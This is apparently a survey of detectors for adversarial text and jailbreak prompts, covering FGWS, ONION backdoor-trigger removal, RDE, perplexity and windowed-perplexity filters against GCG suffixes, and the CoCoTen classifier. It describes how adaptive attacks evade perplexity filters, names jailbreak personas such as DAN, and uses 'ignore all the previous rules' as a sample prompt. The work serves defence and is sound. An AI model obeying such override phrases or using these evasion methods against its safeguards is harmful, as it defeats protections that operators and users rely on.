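Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, studied alterations that rewrite the whole sentence. They fed movie-review sentences to a neural network that paraphrased them using different grammatical structures, and kept the 1,489 paraphrases that changed a sentiment classifier's prediction. Their detector had to distinguish these paraphrases from the human-written originals.

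The detector looks up each word in the Web 1T 5-gram corpus, which has counts for about 14 million common words from roughly 95 billion sentences of web text, and calculates the mean and variance of the counts for each part of speech. These features use only single-word counts, so they can't detect an odd combination of common words. Other features cover how closely related the words in the sentence are, its length, its repeated phrases, and its sequence of parts of speech.

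Half of the sentences were paraphrases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The frequency features alone reached 71.5% accuracy, and all the features together reached 82.0%. In the best-performing setup, adding the Web 1T frequencies to the word-relatedness features raised accuracy only from 73.8% to 74.0%. Some of the paraphrases were also easy to detect, such as one that ends "on the inspired the above the possible the right".

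### Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions

Most attacks on classifiers swapped individual words. One, PWWS, tries the synonyms that the dictionary WordNet lists for a word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. It turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which changed the classifier's prediction from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative.

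In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) observed that word-substitution attacks tend to replace words with much rarer ones. On IMDb movie reviews, the words that the PWWS attack replaced had an average natural log frequency of 6.9 in the classifier's training data, and their substitutes averaged 4.4. The typical substitute was therefore about 12 times rarer.

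Their detector, FGWS, tries to undo the swaps:

1. It marks every word whose log frequency in the training data is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. For each marked word, it collects WordNet synonyms and words with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning).
3. It substitutes the most frequent of these candidates, if that candidate is more frequent than the marked word.
4. It runs the classifier on both versions. If $y$ is the label that the classifier gave the input $X$, and $X'$ is the rewritten version, it flags the input when

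$$f(X)_y-f(X')_y>\gamma$$

where $f(X)_y$ is the classifier's confidence in $y$.

In the example, FGWS changes "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". The classifier returns to 99.9% positive, so its confidence in "negative" drops by about 56 percentage points.

The fourth step prevents many false positives, because replacing a rare word in an unaltered review with a common synonym seldom changes the classifier's prediction. When Mozes and colleagues applied the replacements to unaltered text, the accuracy of RoBERTa, the strongest classifier they tested, fell by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2, a set of single sentences from movie reviews.

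They chose $\delta$ by testing the detector on simulated attacks, and set $\gamma$ so that it flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On the test data, FGWS detected 76.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDb (with a false positive rate of 9.3%) and 65.6% on SST-2 (11.4%). DISP, an earlier detector built from two neural networks, detected 66.2% on IMDb and 59.6% on SST-2 at similar false positive rates. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of adversarial examples on IMDb, depending on the attack and the setting.

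### Why the frequency findings point in opposite directions

Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that altered text uses slightly more frequent words than human text, whereas FGWS depends on altered text using less frequent ones. Different source texts can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the movie-review collection behind SST-2.

The attacks differ mainly in how they produce words. A paraphrasing network writes a new sentence and tends to use common words, so "knee-jerk reactions" became "various responses". In the Web 1T corpus, "responses" occurs about 19 million times and "reactions" about 7 million. A synonym attack replaces a word that a person chose with a synonym from a list. The original word is often common, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer.

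A control experiment by Mozes and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced random words with random synonyms, without trying to fool the classifier, and the frequency gap on IMDb was larger than with PWWS. Average log frequency fell from 7.6 to 3.4. The rarity therefore comes mostly from the synonym lists, and any careless use of a thesaurus would produce it too.

Mozes and colleagues compared each replaced word with its substitute, which isolates the effect of the swap, while Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared the words of whole sentences. There is also less evidence for the 2019 finding, because the paper illustrates it with one pair of sentences and gives no average. On SST-2, part of the FGWS gap comes from substitutes that never occur in the small training set, but without them the average gap for PWWS falls only from 4.8 to 4.0.

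A detector would therefore miss fluent machine-written paraphrases if it flagged only rare words, and synonym swaps if it flagged only common ones. An attacker can also match frequencies deliberately, as the email senders in the 2008 study did. When Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to equally frequent synonyms, the attacks became much less successful because they had fewer words to choose from. The researchers called this test preliminary and left open how FGWS would perform against such attacks.

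### ONION and inserted words

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dealt with backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with a model's training, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, often a meaningless word such as "cf". In "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is unrelated to the words around it.

ONION deletes one word at a time and measures how much the text's perplexity falls. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, the suspicion score of that word is

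$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, and chose the lowest threshold that preserved accuracy on ordinary text. Across their tests, the share of texts containing a trigger that got the attacker's label fell by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by about 1 point.

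The individual deletions were less precise than this suggests. In one SST-2 test, ONION found about 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it removed from poisoned texts were triggers. The others were mostly rare words. These mistakes did little harm because a sentiment classifier can usually classify a text correctly with a word missing. But if a name or number is deleted from a question, a chat model may answer a different question.

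ONION was weaker when the trigger was a complete sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie", presumably because each of its words fits the words around it. The 2024 paper *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* notes that ONION also performs poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure, since there is no odd word to delete.

Long texts are a further problem. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend against attacks on full IMDb reviews. A likely reason is that perplexity averages over all the words, so a single trigger affects it less in a longer text. Suppose ordinary words have a perplexity of 50 and a trigger has a probability of one in a million. Deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity from about 135 to 50 in a ten-word text, but only from 52.5 to 50 in a 200-word text.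 Deleting an ordinary rare word could easily lower it as much. The method is also slow on long texts because it computes a new perplexity for every word.

### Measuring the classifier's internal response

Later detectors relied less on the words and more on what happens inside the classifier. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust density estimation (RDE). Before a neural classifier assigns a label, it converts the text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. RDE estimates where the vectors of ordinary training texts lie and flags a text whose vector falls in a sparse region.

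For each label $k$, it fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, so that the density at $z$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right)$$

The exponent measures how far $z$ is from the centre, allowing for the directions in which ordinary texts vary most. This estimate is unstable with so many dimensions, so RDE first reduces the vector to 100 dimensions and then fits the distribution to the most tightly clustered training texts. RDE needs no adversarial examples for training.

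Yoo and colleagues tested four datasets, four attacks and two classifiers. They dropped two of the 32 combinations because one attack produced too few successful examples on SST-2. RDE had the highest area under the ROC curve in 29 of the remaining 30. The table gives some detection rates for the classifier BERT at a false positive rate of 10%. TextFooler and BAE are also word-swapping attacks, and BAE uses a language model to choose words that suit the context.

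| Dataset and attack | GPT-2 perplexity | FGWS | RDE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb, TextFooler | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDb, BAE | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| SST-2, BAE | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

Perplexity was too weak a signal to be useful here, since one well-chosen synonym barely changes it. FGWS did worse against BAE, whose substitutes are subtler. It did best against PWWS, perhaps because both take synonyms from WordNet, which gives FGWS a good chance of finding the original word.

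The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about RDE and kept altering the text after the label had changed, to move its vector closer to those of ordinary texts. RDE's area under the curve on IMDb fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. The scores of FGWS and perplexity rose, because the extra changes made the wording stranger. An attacker with full access to the model could evade RDE, but only with text that had noticeably more grammatical errors and kept less of the original meaning. These results are a reasonable argument for running a word-based detector alongside one that uses the model's internals.

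*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) measures how stable a classifier's internal vector is. It ranks the words by their influence on the classifier's decision, hides each of the top 20 in turn, and records how far the vector moves. A small neural network then classifies the pattern of movements. On average, the vector moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones.

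Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio, which suggests that the whole altered text is unstable, not just the swapped words. Ranking still improved detection. With the best ranking method, accuracy averaged about 88% over 18 test settings and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. All five results below 85% were against BERT-Attack, which chooses substitutes to fit the context. Transfer to new attacks was also uneven. When Tuck and Verma trained GPS on misspelling attacks and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

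### What changed with chat models

None of these detectors had access to the original sentence, but it still constrained the attacker. The definition used by Yoo and colleagues requires an adversarial example to stay close to a particular text that the classifier labels correctly. A jailbreak has no such original, so its author can write anything that gets the model to answer, even if it reads unnaturally. The result can be optimised gibberish, which is far easier to detect than a substituted synonym, or fluent role-play, which contains no substituted words.

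Chat models also produce free-form text instead of a classifier's fixed labels. FGWS checks whether confidence in a label drops, and RDE requires a separate distribution for each label. To use either on a chat model, a defender would first have to define a comparable label, such as whether the model refuses. The baseline is also harder to choose because a chat model's input isn't limited to one kind of text, such as movie reviews.

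Attacks also became longer. The median SST-2 text has 16 words, and a synonym attack changes only some of them. A jailbreak can add a suffix of 20 tokens or a page of instructions. Deleting one word at a time is a poor way to find such a block, and windowed perplexity suits these attacks better. Suppose a 20-token request with a perplexity of 50 precedes a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 8,000. Deleting one suffix token lowers the overall perplexity from about 632 to 592, a drop of 40. The lone trigger in the ten-word text above produced a drop of 85, so each suffix token would get a lower suspicion score than that trigger, even though the prompt as a whole is much stranger.

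## Perplexity filters for optimised suffixes

GCG, the automated search behind most gibberish suffixes, appeared in July 2023. Its output was so unlike normal writing that perplexity filtering seemed an obvious defence. By November, three groups had tested perplexity filters against GCG, and all three reported high detection rates. Later attackers searched for suffixes that read more naturally, and the filters did less well against them. Researchers still use the 2023 filters as baselines, and much of the later work tries to fix particular weaknesses in them.

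### From pair counts to a language model

Unlike a bigram table, a language model bases each token's probability on all of the preceding text. GPT-2 computes a score $z_v$ for each of the 50,257 tokens $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P(w\mid\text{preceding text})=\frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v)}$$

Here $w$ is the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the model to give high scores to tokens that followed similar passages in its training text.

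Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so every token gets some probability and the filter needs no smoothing rule. Even if a pair such as "powerful tea" never occurs in the training text, its score is finite. Its probability depends on how "powerful", "tea" and similar words are used in that text.

The longer context also changes which tokens look strange. A bigram table gives a rare surname the same low score every time it follows the same word, while a language model typically gives it a low probability at first and a much higher one later, because names tend to recur. Context can also make a common pair suspicious. "To eat" is usually unremarkable, but "eat" is unlikely after "the lawyer asked the judge to".

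Running a neural network takes more computation than looking up a value in a table, but not much more if the network is small. One pass through a prompt gives the probabilities of all its tokens, and Hu and colleagues point out that the smallest GPT-2 needs less than 1 GB of memory and no graphics processor. The scores are harder to explain, however. An operator can look up how often a pair occurs in a corpus, but can't trace a neural network's probability to a similar record. Boreiko and colleagues also object that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

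### GPT-2 perplexity with a fixed threshold

Alon and Kamfonas used the published GCG code to generate 1,407 attack prompts. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks from a public collection of prompts said to have worked on GPT-4. For comparison, they scored about 175,000 prompts from seven collections of ordinary text.

| Collection | Contents | Prompts |
|---|---|---:|
| Tapir | Instructions for a chat model | 116,862 |
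| Open-Platypus | Science and reasoning questions | 24,926 |
| SQuAD v2 | Passages, each with a question | 11,873 |
| Code search | Instructions about Python code | 10,000 |
| Puffin | Users' messages to GPT-4 | 6,994 |
| BoolQ | Passages, each with a yes/no question | 3,270 |
| DocRED | Passages of several sentences | 998 |

The generated attacks formed two clusters, and the low-perplexity cluster consisted of the prompts the search started from. These didn't work as jailbreaks when Alon and Kamfonas tried them, so the share of working attacks with perplexity above 1,000 was probably higher than the reported nearly 90%.

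Ordinary prompts were the harder problem. Alon and Kamfonas considered thresholds of 400 and 997, and concluded that false positives were a serious obstacle to a plain perplexity filter. This is partly a matter of numbers. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in their data were attacks, so a filter that flagged just 1% of the ordinary prompts would raise about 1,750 false alarms, more than the total number of attacks. (Tapir supplies two thirds of the ordinary prompts, so any pooled false positive rate mainly describes Tapir.)

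Short messages caused much of the trouble. Some messages in Puffin, such as "ok", "thanks" and "Continue", got no perplexity score. The usual calculation skips the first token because nothing comes before it, which leaves nothing to average in a one-token message. These messages make sense as replies in a conversation, but a filter that scores each message by itself needs a separate rule for them.

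To reduce the false positives, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They compared it with fixed thresholds by F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to the detection rate $R$ than to the precision $P$:

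$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

A filter with a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 90% has an F1 of 0.64 and an F2 of 0.78. Choosing F2 means treating a missed attack as worse than a false alarm.

The classifier reportedly resolved the false positives. In the test data it caught 355 of the 359 generated attacks (98.9%) but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people. The combined detection rate was 93%, mostly because the test contained so few human jailbreaks. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have been 49%. The human jailbreaks were fluent prose, and their perplexity and length did not distinguish them from the ordinary prompts.

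### Why shorter attacks score higher

Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic axes and found that the successful attacks fell roughly along a straight, downward-sloping line, with shorter attacks having higher perplexity. Most of this pattern follows from the way perplexity averages over tokens rather than from anything specific to GCG.

Suppose a prompt consists of a request of $r$ tokens with perplexity $P_r$ and a suffix of $s$ tokens with perplexity $P_s$. With $n=r+s$, the perplexity of the whole prompt satisfies

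$$\log\mathrm{PPL}=\frac{r\log P_r+s\log P_s}{n}=\log P_r+\frac{s}{n}\log\frac{P_s}{P_r}$$

The equation is exact if $P_s$ comes from token probabilities computed with the request in view, because the logarithms of those probabilities add up. The argument requires only that the suffix has about the same number of tokens whatever the request, and that $P_r$ and $P_s$ don't change much with length. GCG normally met the first condition, and its suffixes in these experiments were typically 20 tokens long. Under these conditions, the second term shrinks as the request gets longer, and the perplexity falls towards that of ordinary text.

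The table shows this for an invented 20-token suffix that follows a request with a perplexity of 64. Each suffix token has a probability of one in a million. The last column gives the highest perplexity of any 10-token stretch.

| Total tokens | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest 10-token window |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 120 | 320 | 1,000,000 |
| 240 | 143 | 1,000,000 |
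| 480 | 96 | 1,000,000 |
| 960 | 78 | 1,000,000 |

The suffix is identical in every row, but whether a fixed perplexity threshold catches it depends on the length of the prompt. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would catch it in prompts of up to 70 tokens, and one with a threshold of 400 in prompts of up to 105.

On logarithmic axes, the formula produces a curve that flattens out as length increases. A straight line would require each doubling of the length to divide the perplexity by the same factor, but the successive factors in the table are 25, 5, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.2. Over a narrow range of lengths, and with the scatter of real prompts, the curve would be hard to distinguish from a line. The formula explains the downward slope well, but it gives no reason to expect the same slope in longer prompts. If an attack's suffix grew in proportion to its request, there would be no slope.

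At any given length, the attack in the table still scores higher than the request would by itself, so the suffix's high perplexity is not an artefact. The apparent law connecting perplexity and length is an artefact, because it would hold for any fixed block of improbable text attached to a normal passage of varying length.

Innocent text can also contain such a block. The opening words of a message are often hard to predict because the model has little context for them, and in a short message they make up most of the average. A typo has a similar effect. The misspelled "goodd" in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* multiplied the perplexity of a four-word sentence by more than seven. If that sentence has five tokens, the same extra surprise in a 100-token message would raise its perplexity by only about 11%.

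The formula also suggests why adding length helped the classifier. Multiplying out the division by $n$ gives

$$n\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}}{P_r}=s\log\frac{P_s}{P_r}$$

The left side is the prompt's total surprise beyond that of ordinary text of the same length. It is about 193 in every row of the table, and a classifier given both perplexity and length can learn to approximate it. LightGBM may have done something like this, although a 2D boundary learned from examples could also reflect other regularities in the data.

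Correcting for length does not make the filter reliable on long prompts, because small differences in style add up over hundreds of tokens and can outweigh a short gibberish suffix. An ordinary 960-token text in a slightly unusual style might have a perplexity of 80 instead of 64. Its total excess would be about 214, which is more than the suffix contributes.

### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity deals with this problem by using the highest average over any stretch of $w$ tokens:

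$$\text{score}=\max_{W}\left(-\frac1w\sum_{i\in W}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $W$ ranges over the stretches and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Each token's probability still depends on all the text before it, including text outside its window. In the 960-token prompt above, 94 of the 96 windows look ordinary and the other two have a perplexity of one million.

If the windows don't overlap, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one 10-token window, but a 10-token suffix may fall half in one window and half in the next, giving each a perplexity of only 8,000. If a 5-token suffix is split three and two, the window with three of its tokens would score about 1,160. An innocent message could get the same score from a drug name containing three improbable tokens, so a threshold low enough to catch the split suffix would also flag that message. Overlapping windows avoid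 these splits, but a 10-token window still averages a 5-token suffix with five normal tokens.

A smaller window mixes a short suffix with less normal text, but it also makes the filter more sensitive to isolated rare words. With $w=1$, the score depends only on the most surprising token in the prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens as baselines for changepoint detection, a newer method that looks for where a prompt's statistics shift.

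### Filters tested against informed attackers

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter in September 2023. They attacked five chat models of about seven billion parameters with 20-token GCG suffixes optimised on two of those models, Vicuna and Guanaco. Each model filtered its own prompts by computing their perplexity. The windowed filter used non-overlapping stretches of 10 tokens.

In the first test, the attackers knew nothing about the filters. The plain filter let through 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter also stopped essentially all of them.

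Both thresholds were the highest scores in AdvBench. This makes them fragile, because each depends on one prompt and a larger collection would probably contain a higher-scoring one. AdvBench's short, clearly worded English requests are also less varied than what users type. On AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions, the same thresholds produced the following false positive rates. The second column shows how often the unfiltered attack succeeded.

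| Model | Attack success rate | False positives, plain filter | False positives, windowed filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter flagged more ordinary prompts than the whole-prompt filter on three models and fewer on the other two. Scoring shorter stretches of text didn't automatically make it stricter, because it had its own, higher threshold, set at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench.

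In the second test, the attacker had full knowledge of the filter. The researchers changed the search to look for low perplexity as well as a compliant answer, and varied the weight on each goal. With a moderate weight on perplexity, almost all of the resulting prompts passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Any more weight on perplexity made the attack ineffective. Even at the moderate weight, the attack succeeded only about as often as the harmful request did with no suffix.

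Alon and Kamfonas summarise the work of Jain and colleagues as blocking about 80% of adaptive attacks at a false positive rate of roughly 7%. The 80% figure is right for the windowed filter, which let 20% of the attacks through, but not for the plain filter, which adaptive attacks almost always got past. The 7% figure doesn't match the average false positive rate of either filter, which was 8.9% for the windowed filter and 6.3% for the plain one. Jain and colleagues describe the false positive rate as about one in ten ordinary prompts.

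The 80% also depends on the length of the suffix. In a further comparison at the same weight, the windowed filter blocked 83% of the attacks with 20-token suffixes, 68% with 10-token suffixes and 73% with 5-token suffixes. Attack success rates for the three lengths were 32%, 52% and 34%. If passing the filter and succeeding were independent, between 5% and 17% of the attacks would have done both, but they probably aren't, because the optimiser traded one against the other.

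Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of the available optimisers and didn't claim that the filters were secure. Attackers had easily broken similar detectors for images, which can be changed by tiny amounts in millions of places at once. A text optimiser has to swap whole tokens and try a great many of them. The attack budget in these experiments was 513,000 model evaluations, and Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They left open whether better optimisers would remove this protection. According to Boreiko and colleagues, the low success rates had created unwarranted confidence, and stronger adaptive attacks remained almost as effective when they had to pass a perplexity filter.

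The same experiments showed how a system could use such a filter without refusing one user in ten. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model read it cut the success rate of ordinary GCG attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt reduced the quality of answers to normal instructions by roughly 10 to 15%. If the system paraphrased only the flagged prompts, most users would be unaffected, and those flagged by mistake would get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. The protection depends heavily on the model, however. Alpaca, another model tested, answered 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix, so removing the suffix could not prevent those answers.

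### Labelling individual tokens

A defender using a fixed window has to choose its length without knowing how long the next suffix will be. Hu and colleagues instead label each token as ordinary ($c_i=0$) or adversarial ($c_i=1$), so the calculation also determines the length of the anomalous stretch.

The filter compares two explanations of each token. Under the first, the token comes from normal language, and GPT-2 supplies its probability $p_{0,i}$. Under the second, it comes from an optimiser, which is assumed to pick at random from all printable tokens, so that each has the same probability $p_{1,i}$. Optimisers don't pick at random, but nobody has a simple formula for how they choose tokens.

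Choosing the better explanation separately for each token would work badly, since normal text contains rare words and suffixes contain common ones. Hu and colleagues therefore charge for every switch between labels. The best set of labels is the one that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i}+c_i\log p_{1,i}\right]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The first sum measures how poorly the labels fit the tokens. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each switch between labels, an idea from a statistical method, the fused lasso. The third adds $\mu$ for each adversarial label. The defaults are $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$, and the negative $\mu$ makes the method slightly more likely to flag tokens.

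Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, so that $\log p_{1,i}$ is about −10.8. A token to which GPT-2 gives a probability of one in a million has $\log p_{0,i}=-13.8$, and labelling it adversarial lowers the first sum by 3 and the third by 1, for a total reduction of 4. If a single such token occurs in the middle of a normal sentence, labelling it requires two switches, which add 40, so the method does not flag it. Labelling twenty such tokens at the end of a prompt gives a reduction of 80 and requires only one switch, which adds 20, so the method flags all of them.

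The same penalty keeps common words inside a suffix from being missed. Labelling a token with a probability of 1/64 as adversarial adds 5.7 points, while exempting it from the middle of a flagged stretch would add 40.

If $\lambda$ is zero, the method judges each token alone. A very large $\lambda$ forces the same label on the entire prompt, much like a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Useful values lie in between, and Hu and colleagues say the best choice depends on how long the adversarial stretches tend to be.

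A prompt of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, but the program doesn't need to try them all. At each token it keeps two running totals, the lowest penalty so far if the token is ordinary and the lowest if it is adversarial. Each total depends only on the previous two and the penalty for switching labels. After the last token, the program takes the lower total and traces its path backwards to recover the labels. The work grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Hu and colleagues give the first token the same probability under both labels, because in their trials the method often flagged it merely for having no context.

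Their second version turns these costs into probabilities. It treats the labels as a chain of random variables, each linked to its neighbours and to its own token, and gives each complete set of labels a probability proportional to the exponential of minus its cost. In the example above, the cost of flagging the suffix is 60 points lower than that of flagging nothing, so that set of labels is about 10²⁶ times as probable. The probability that a token is adversarial is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets in which it is labelled adversarial. A similar calculation gives the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens.

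For a prompt requesting a plan to steal from a charity, this last probability was 0.99997. Adding a GCG suffix reduced it to about 10⁻²⁷. The figure is a posterior probability, although Hu and colleagues call it a p-value, so it depends on how the method models normal and adversarial text. The method assumes that normal text follows GPT-2's predictions and that adversarial text consists of uniformly random tokens. Unusual text that fits neither assumption will still get a seemingly conclusive number, so operators shouldn't read 10⁻²⁷ as a real error rate.

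In the main test, both versions correctly sorted all 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and all 107 without, using probabilities from each of eight language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. For single tokens, one set of results for the smallest GPT-2 gives a precision of about 0.90 and a recall of 0.98 (F1 0.94). Another set, apparently for the same model, gives 0.99 and 0.96 (F1 0.98), and the paper's tables don't explain the difference. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better, while the Llama 2 models reached an F1 above 0.99.

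The perfect prompt-level score came from an easy test. All of the clean prompts were plain requests from the data published with GCG, which Jain and colleagues also used to set their thresholds. Their much simpler filter also separated attacks from clean requests almost perfectly on that data, and it produced false positives only on normal instructions. Even for plain requests, 107 cases without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 2.8%. The test contained no code, web addresses or tables, so it gives little idea of how the method would perform on real traffic.

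The method also locates the suffix, so an operator could delete the flagged text and let the model answer the rest, or show a reviewer which tokens caused the alarm. It should handle long prompts better than a whole-prompt average does, because flagging a suffix at the end takes only one switch, however much text precedes it.

The default settings also limit what it can catch. For a suffix of $s$ tokens at the end of an otherwise ordinary prompt, flagging is worthwhile only if the suffix's average surprise exceeds

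$$\log(\text{number of printable tokens})-1+\frac{20}{s}$$

With 20 tokens, the last two terms cancel. In the example, the suffix would need a perplexity above 50,000, so it must be harder to predict than tokens drawn at random. This is possible because GPT-2 puts most of its probability on a few plausible continuations and gives the others less than an equal share. GCG's suffixes evidently exceeded this threshold in the test. A suffix made of readable words would have a far lower perplexity, and lowering the threshold would flag more ordinary text.

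Readable attacks soon became the more relevant test. Shi and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on malicious instructions aimed at Google's Gemini models. The filter worked extremely well against Beam Search, an attack that produces unreadable strings of tokens, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable text.

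## Classifying prompts by their co-occurrence matrices

Human-written jailbreaks in fluent prose got past Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity classifier. A defender who has collected such jailbreaks can instead train a classifier on prompts labelled "jailbreak" or "benign" to learn which words and word pairs distinguish them. For example, "Do Anything Now" is normal English, but it is the name of a well-known jailbreak persona, DAN, and a classifier can learn to associate it with jailbreaks.

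*CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) classifies prompts by which pairs of words occur together in them. The method records each prompt's co-occurrences, compresses them into a short list of numbers, and labels the prompt according to the labelled prompts closest to it.

### One matrix per prompt

CoCoTen first lists every distinct word in the collection of prompts. If there are $N$ distinct words, each prompt gets an $N \times N$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of times words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other in that prompt.

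Take the prompts "ignore all the previous rules" and "explain all the chess rules", which contain seven different words between them. With a window of three words, each word co-occurs with up to two words on either side. The first prompt gives this matrix:

| | all | the | rules | ignore | previous | explain | chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **all** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
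| **the** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **rules** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **ignore** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **previous** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **explain** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **chess** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second gives this one:

| | all | the | rules | ignore | previous | explain | chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **all** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
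| **the** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **rules** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **ignore** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **previous** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **explain** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **chess** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt has seven pairs, and each matrix has 14 ones because every pair in this example counts in both directions, regardless of word order. The prompts share two pairs, "all" with "the" and "the" with "rules".

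Stacking the matrices gives a three-dimensional array, or tensor, here of size 7 × 7 × 2. Tensors for real collections are enormous and contain almost all zeros. With 10,000 different words, each matrix has 100 million entries, but a 100-word prompt has only 390 word pairs within a five-word window, so at most 780 entries are above zero. A program can save memory by storing only the nonzero entries.

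### Ten numbers per prompt

CoCoTen compresses the tensor with CP decomposition, which approximates it as a sum of $R$ simple patterns:

$$X_{ijk}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}$$

Here $X_{ijk}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$ in prompt $k$. For each pattern $r$, the numbers $a_{ir}$ and $b_{jr}$ determine which words the pattern pairs, and $c_{kr}$ is its strength in prompt $k$. The rank, $R$, is the number of patterns.

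One pattern in the example pairs "ignore" and "previous" with "all" and "the". All four pairs occur in the first prompt and none in the second, so the pattern's $c$ values are 1 and 0. Another pattern pairs "the" with "all" and "rules", and its $c$ values are 1 and 1. Ten such patterns are enough to reproduce both matrices exactly.

Kadali and Papalexakis mostly report results for a rank of 10 and a window of five words. At that rank, the decomposition summarises thousands of prompts with ten patterns, so it can keep only the broadest regularities. A common way to find the patterns is to hold two of the three sets of numbers fixed, choose the third to minimise the squared error, and repeat this for each set in turn until the error stops falling.

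After that, CoCoTen uses only the $c$ values, which represent each prompt as a list of ten numbers. It classifies a new prompt by k-nearest neighbours, labelling it a jailbreak if most of the closest labelled prompts are jailbreaks. This can work with very few labels if the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters.

The same lists let CoCoTen rank prompts by how adversarial they supposedly are. With $M$ prompts and $\mathbf{c}_k$ as the list for prompt $k$, the ranking uses the distance of each prompt from the average, or centroid:

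$$\mathbf{m}=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf{c}_k,\qquad d_k=\lVert\mathbf{c}_k-\mathbf{m}\rVert$$

The paper describes the method as using the centroid of all the prompts, but its results refer to a separate centroid for each class. The three top-ranked jailbreaks in one collection were a DAN prompt, a prompt for an "alter ego" AI, and one about a "typewriter machine" that follows the opposite of OpenAI's policies.

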